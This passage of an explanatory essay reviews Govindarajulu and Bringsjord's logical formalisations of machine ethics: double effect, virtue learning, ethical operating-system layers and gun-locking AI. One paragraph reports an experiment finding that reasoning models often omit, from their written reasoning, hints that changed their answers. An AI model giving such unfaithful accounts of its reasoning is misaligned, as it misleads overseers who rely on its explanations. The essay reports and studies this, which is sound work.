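The exception requires a particular kind of self-knowledge, because a robot might know that unit 7 will be destroyed without realising that it is unit 7. Govindarajulu and colleagues therefore list beliefs about oneself, as oneself, among the things a logic for ethics must be able to express. They describe ShadowProver's algorithm for a fragment of DCEC that cannot express such beliefs.

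### Two rival models

Others had programmed the doctrine before Govindarajulu and Bringsjord. In *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (2015), Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia wrote a simplified event calculus for answer set programming, in which a programmer states rules and a solver finds the sets of facts that satisfy them. They added a model of causality and tested the system on the trolley problem and double effect. Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya also used logic programming, but they decided whether a harm is a means by using counterfactuals, which Berreby and colleagues deliberately avoided.

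Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call Pereira and Saptawijaya's work "truly excellent" at the propositional level, but object that neither rival system can handle states of mind properly. Both systems are extensional, meaning they allow the kind of substitution that led to the contradiction about Moe. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also argue that double effect needs the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists" to range over effects and their utilities.

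The objection is sound in principle, but the trolley simulations do not show that it matters in practice. They involve one agent with one intention and require no reasoning about what others know. Berreby and colleagues tested their system on the same kind of problem with a less expressive logic. DCEC's advantage should appear in cases such as self-sacrifice, where the verdict depends on what the agent knows about itself.

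The individual conditions of double effect can be written in DCEC, but the complete test cannot. An outside observer can check an act, but an agent in the model cannot know that its own act, or anyone else's, passes. The authors hoped to fix this in a later version.

### Can the check be added to any system?

According to the paper's abstract, the check can be added to a system of any design, including a deep neural network, as long as the system "exposes a few parameters". These parameters are demanding. At every moment, the checker needs access to what the system intends and what it regards as prohibited. It also needs a utility function and a model of what each act would cause.

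The authors use two self-driving cars with the same utility function to explain why the test cannot rely on behaviour alone. Each car must hit either a human or a dog, and both hit the dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and does so whenever it can, so its act fails the test even though the other car's identical act passes. The checker also cannot work out intentions from utilities. Winning a million dollars has high utility for most people, but few intend to do it because they know it is out of reach.

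The information is easy to get from some systems. A classical planner receives an explicit goal and looks for a sequence of actions that reaches it, so its intention is that goal. The paper proposes that an effect is a means to a later one if an earlier action in the plan requires it. This test is only a sketch, and it does not check that the earlier action contributes to the later effect. The information is harder to get from systems that only maximise a reward. The paper also suggests breaking these systems' states into separate variables, to distinguish good effects from bad ones, and giving the systems explicit goals.

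They concede that a complete black box cannot be verified. It could report its intentions in words, but the check would then depend on those reports being truthful.

This is now a practical question, because language models readily give reasons for what they do. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested such reasons by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. A double effect checker that took its premises about intention from such explanations could reach wrong verdicts even if its proofs were valid.

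## What else has he argued about building ethical machines?

The double effect model evaluates one act at a time. In 2018 Govindarajulu also tried to formalise virtue ethics, in which the right act is the one a virtuous person would perform. Virtue ethics seems hard to program because it is about character and offers neither rules to apply nor a quantity to maximise. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh gave a first version in DCEC in *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (2018) and soon revised it in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (2018). The RAIR Lab dates the published revision to 2019 and lists Vasanth Sarathy as a fourth author.

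Govindarajulu and his co-authors are interested in virtue ethics partly because people might find a virtuous robot easier to understand and predict, if virtues are stable and consistent. They do not recommend virtue ethics over its rivals.

### Learning from people one admires

The model follows the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. People can use the word "water" correctly without knowing any chemistry, because they can point to the stuff. On her theory, they learn what "honesty" means in a similar way, by pointing to people they admire. Govindarajulu and colleagues turn this into four steps:

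1. **Admiration.** A learner admires another agent's act if it is pleased and believes that the act has positive total utility.
2. **Exemplar.** An agent whom the learner has admired at least n times becomes an exemplar. The admired acts can all be different.
3. **Trait.** The learner observes the exemplar doing the same kind of thing in several situations, and works out what the situations have in common.
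4. **Adoption.** From then on, the learner does the same whenever such a situation arises.

In simplified notation, the first step is

admires(l, b, α) ↔ pleased(l) ∧ **B**(l, l ≠ b ∧ b did α ∧ utility(α) > 0)

where l is the learner, b the other agent and α the act. The condition l ≠ b prevents the learner from admiring itself.

The third step uses anti-unification, which compares expressions and replaces the parts that differ with a variable. From "Jill likes Jack" and "Jill likes Jim", it produces "Jill likes x". Govindarajulu and his co-authors chose it because people often learn a virtue from one or two examples, while deep learning usually needs a great many.

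They tested the model on a small marketplace. Seller a has a new item and an old one, and describes both accurately when asked. Agent d observes this and learns the trait of saying something when d believes that it is true and that saying it has positive utility. When asked about a different item, d answers truthfully. ShadowProver, extended with the new definitions, took 3.6 seconds.

The simulation tests only the last two steps, because the premises already stated that d regards a as an exemplar and the program did not have to identify one. The resulting trait of honesty gives d a reason to speak, but it does not forbid lying, and d can still keep quiet about a truth that would do more harm than good.

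### What the virtue model leaves out

Most of the moral judgment is in the utility function, which someone has to supply. A learner whose function gave a high value to successful fraud would admire swindlers and copy them. Govindarajulu and colleagues list the nature and source of these functions among their open questions. They also criticize the philosopher Thomas Hurka's earlier formal account of virtue on the grounds that nobody has shown how it differs from consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their results. Their own model is open to the same objection, since a learner admires an act for its results.

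The model defines a virtuous agent as one whom at least n others regard as an exemplar, so the most admired member of a gang of swindlers would count as virtuous. A virtue is supposed to be a trait that at least n virtuous agents share, but the printed formula omits "virtuous", so taken literally it would count any common habit as a virtue.

A learner can also copy the wrong things, because the trait it adopts need not be related to the acts it admired. Someone who admires a surgeon for saving lives, and believes that she always smokes after work, would take up smoking.

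Two changes in the revision have awkward results. The May 2018 version required that an admired act have no bad effects at all, so a learner could not admire a doctor who gives morphine to a dying patient. The revision drops this requirement, but a learner can now admire someone who harms one person as a means of helping several others, which double effect forbids. The May 2018 version also required the exemplar to act the same way in a large fraction of the relevant situations. The revision counts only how many times the exemplar did so, so a seller who told the truth three times and lied a hundred times could still qualify as honest.

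Govindarajulu and his co-authors call the formalisation "embryonic". They say it lacks an account of uncertainty, that more complex traits may need a more sophisticated learning method, and that they have yet to try it on realistic cases.

*Demystifying "Value Alignment"* (2018), a short conference paper by Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Sen, addresses the gap between values and conduct. "Value alignment" usually means getting an AI system to pursue what people value. According to its subtitle, the paper's task is to link axiology, the theory of what is good and bad, to ethical principles within a formal logic. The link matters because values alone do not determine what a machine may do. In the trolley problem, a utilitarian and a follower of double effect can agree on how bad each death is and still disagree about pushing the man.

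### Ethics in the operating system

In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* (2015), Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine terrorists who steal a military robot and delete its ethical software. They can do this easily because the software is just another program running on top of the operating system. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord propose that every robot's operating system contain an "ethical substrate", a layer that separates all the robot's higher-level programs from its sensors and motors. Every planned action would have to pass through this layer, and ideally every newly installed program would too.

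Their other example is a hospital robot in 2084. Its owner has added an empathy module that no one expects to be dangerous. The robot is caring for a dying man whose young daughter will be left with nothing. After coming across a television drama about a chemistry teacher with cancer who makes illegal drugs to provide for his family, the robot decides to do the same.

A simplified version of the case shows why it isn't enough to check each module separately. The relevant premises come from different places:

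| Source | Premises |
|---|---|
| Empathy module | the robot ought to take care of the patient's needs |
| Information module | the patient needs money; the robot has no legal way to earn it |
| Robot's general knowledge | taking care of this need means giving him money; to give money, the robot must have it; it can get it only by selling drugs or by legal work; selling drugs is illegal |
| Designers | the robot must not do anything illegal |

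Each module passes when checked on its own. The empathy module contains nothing about money, and the check of the information module leaves out the designers' ban. But when the substrate combines all the premises, the theorem prover SNARK finds a contradiction.

The substrate could then reject the new module or look for the smallest change that makes the premises consistent. But the smallest change isn't necessarily the best one morally, because deleting the ban on illegal acts is no bigger a change than deleting the duty to the patient. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that a ban on all illegal acts "may not always be proper".

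The proposal also requires each module to come with a list of what it treats as obligatory, optional and forbidden, and a description of what it knows and can do. The module itself can work in any way, "even by throwing darts at a wall". The chapter assumes that the developer supplies this information or that a program can construct it. Getting this information is the hard part for a large neural network, as it was for the double effect checker.

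In 2015 the two researchers could not build the substrate because they had no access to the operating systems of medical or military robots. The ethical system they were developing for a real robot had four layers, from fast, shallow checks up to DCEC and a still more expressive logic. The robot used this system only when a situation seemed ethically charged, which they concede falls short of their own requirement. Proving that the substrate works correctly would also be difficult, because very few people can do formal verification. They suggest crowdsourcing this work through games, and cite Govindarajulu's thesis as a contribution. A 2018 chapter with three co-authors, *Ethical Operating Systems*, develops the proposal further.

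### Guns that refuse to fire

Bringsjord and colleagues apply these ideas to preventing mass shootings. They propose an AI system that guards a gun and locks it when firing would be wrong. In their imagined version of the 2019 shooting at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, the system disables the attacker's rifle in the car park and alerts the police.

They ran two simulations. In the first, the system blocks an attacker. It needs a reason why killing is wrong, and the one they chose is that it ends a person's chance of reaching any future goal. Their definition of preventing someone from reaching a goal has four parts:

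1. The attacker knows that the victim wants something and intends to get it.
2. The attacker knows that the victim plans an act that will achieve it unless the attacker interferes.
3. The attacker knows that shooting will block the goal.
4. The attacker shoots.

ShadowProver took less than a second to prove that the gun must lock. In the second simulation, a police officer wants to shoot the attacker to save four colleagues. Double effect permits this, and ShadowProver took three seconds to prove that the gun must not lock.

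The definition fits a mass shooting badly, because someone who fires into a crowd knows nothing about the particular plans of the people in it, though he does know that they intend to go on living. The accompanying rule is also very broad. It forbids preventing other people from achieving their goals unless double effect permits it, so taken literally it would forbid winning a game of chess.

The second result may also be right for the wrong reason. If the simulation used the means test from 2017, the program would delete everything about the attacker and check whether the four officers still survive. They would, because nobody would be threatening them, so the test would count his death as a side effect even though the officer shoots him to stop him.

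In practice, the hard part would be obtaining the premises. According to the paper, a guarding system must be able to find out what the human intends and whether the act is forbidden, but both simulations are given suitable premises at the start. A real gun would have to distinguish an attacker from someone defending himself within moments, using only what its sensors pick up.

Bringsjord and colleagues reply to three objections. The first is that the system could simply enforce the law. They answer that it should behave ethically even where local laws are bad. The second is that hackers could alter the ethical controls, so they propose building these into hardware that nobody can alter. The third is that some manufacturers would still make guns without the controls, and attackers could get them, as the killers at the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris got smuggled rifles. They answer that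 AI systems throughout "a sensor-rich city" could spot the attackers on their way. This extends the proposal from locking a gun to surveilling a whole city, and the paper does not discuss the loss of privacy or how often the system might stop the wrong person.

The "more" in the paper's title refers to uses such as a car that will not start for a drunk driver. That case is much easier because it requires measuring alcohol, not inferring what the driver intends.

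### The encyclopedia entry

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu reached a wider readership with their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Artificial Intelligence*, first published in 2018. It covers the history of AI, competing definitions, the main methods and the philosophical arguments about whether machines can think. It still describes tests of self-driving cars "as of mid 2018", so any later revision has probably been light. Some of its judgments are out of date, such as the claim that the most articulate computers "still can't meaningfully debate a sharp toddler".

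The section on moral AI mostly describes the authors' own approach. They argue that the most general way to build an ethical machine is to give it a moral code, written in a logic expressive enough to hold that code, and ensure that it always follows the code. They say the field is not currently concerned with where the code comes from. They also argue for checking a robot by proof before it is deployed, because a proof, unlike testing, can cover infinitely many situations. However, the proof is only as reliable as its description of the robot and its surroundings.

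### A dispute about machine learning

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's general case for logic starts from the danger of capable machines. In *Are Autonomous-and-Creative Machines Intrinsically Untrustworthy?* (2018), they argued that a machine with both qualities will tend to be untrustworthy. They broadened the worry in Nallur, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, a paper in which the two of them debate the computer scientists Vivek Nallur and Louise Dennis. There they hold that any artificial agent that is powerful, autonomous and intelligent is dangerous, and they offer a remedy in four steps:

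1. Choose an ethical theory and a more specific code that falls under it.
2. Automate reasoning with the theory and the code.
3. Build that reasoning into the operating system.
4. Install the result in a robot.

They also claim that it is "mathematically impossible" to automate machine ethics with machine learning alone. They argue that ethical principles are statements, such as "premeditated murder is wrong", and that a trained network does not express statements. Applying a principle also depends on the facts of a new situation, which are not in any data about the past.

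Bringsjord and Govindarajulu base their claim that machines cannot genuinely learn such principles on *Do Machine-Learning Machines Learn?* (2018), which they wrote with Shreya Banerjee and John Hummel. In their reference list, Bringsjord and colleagues describe the paper as answering the question in its title "with a resounding No". The paper takes its standard for real learning from mathematics, where a student has to understand a definition and be able to prove that an answer is correct. By that standard, most decent people have not learned ethics either. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu themselves remark that most people cannot explain the difference between two forms of utilitarianism.

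The impossibility claim is too strong. Principles being statements does not show that a trained system cannot work with them. Language models now work with statements all the time and apply them to situations that were not in their training data. Only evidence can settle whether they do so reliably.

Dennis takes a more practical view, arguing that some settings need rigorous ethical reasoning behind every decision, others need only transparent rules for overseeing another system, and in a few, machine learning may be enough. Her main criticism of the logical approach is that correct reasoning can start from badly chosen premises. Suppose a smart home follows the doctrine of double effect and has to turn on the lights for an evacuation at night. Using electricity counts as a harm, so if the program treats that harm as intended, it won't turn on the lights. Someone has to specify that using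 electricity is harmless or unintended, and someone else should check this. She adds that it is far from clear what it means for a machine to intend something.

Nallur objects to the first step because real problems often involve conflicting principles. His example is a robot that lets relatives see and talk to an elderly person over video. When she is in her bedroom, her privacy conflicts with her carer's need to check on her. He would have the robot consult the recorded preferences of the people affected. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu largely concede the problem. As far as they can tell, the main ethical theories all contradict one another, and they say they can't yet recommend a solution.

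The four also disagree about whether artificial moral agents already exist. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu present the claim that they do as a theorem. They define a moral agent as an artificial agent capable of the four steps, and adopt a notion of free will that depends on what a system could do, even if its program determines what it will do. Dennis and Nallur accept that the theorem follows from these definitions but doubt that the definitions capture what most people mean by a moral agent. Almost all of the theorem's content is in the definitions, so proving it does little to resolve the disagreement.

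Despite their differences, Nallur and colleagues would all be extremely wary of letting machines make life-and-death decisions. All four also think that most current systems whose decisions have ethical impact should use formal methods, backed by testing and monitoring. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also look forward to a time when only formally verified systems may make such decisions.

### Written principles and trained judgment

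AI companies have mostly taken a different approach. Much of their work falls under AI alignment, the study of how to make systems act in line with human intentions and values. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a 2025 survey of machine ethics, finds only a partial overlap with a broad survey of alignment.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) is a good example. The Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave, and the update reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI retired much of the detailed guidance on style. It reasons that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, but must stay within firm boundaries that the company sets. It is exploring training methods meant to teach models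 why the principles matter.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu were right that a machine's ethics would need written principles. But OpenAI trains its models to apply them, rather than using a theorem prover to derive decisions. This largely avoids Dennis's problem with the lights, because a language model does not need a programmer to tell it that using electricity in an evacuation is acceptable. Training also allows for principles as vague as "care", which nobody has managed to define in DCEC.

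The drawback of a language model is that nobody can prove what it will do. When ShadowProver gives a bad verdict, a person can read the proof and find the faulty premise. A language model's stated reasons are a less reliable guide to how it reached its answer, as the experiments with hints showed.

The two routes could be combined by having a language model describe a situation in formal terms and a theorem prover check the proposed act against fixed rules. A valid proof would not make up for a mistake in the model's description. Bringsjord and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they "would be thrilled" if someone could integrate machine learning with rigorous ethical principles in a way that people can verify.
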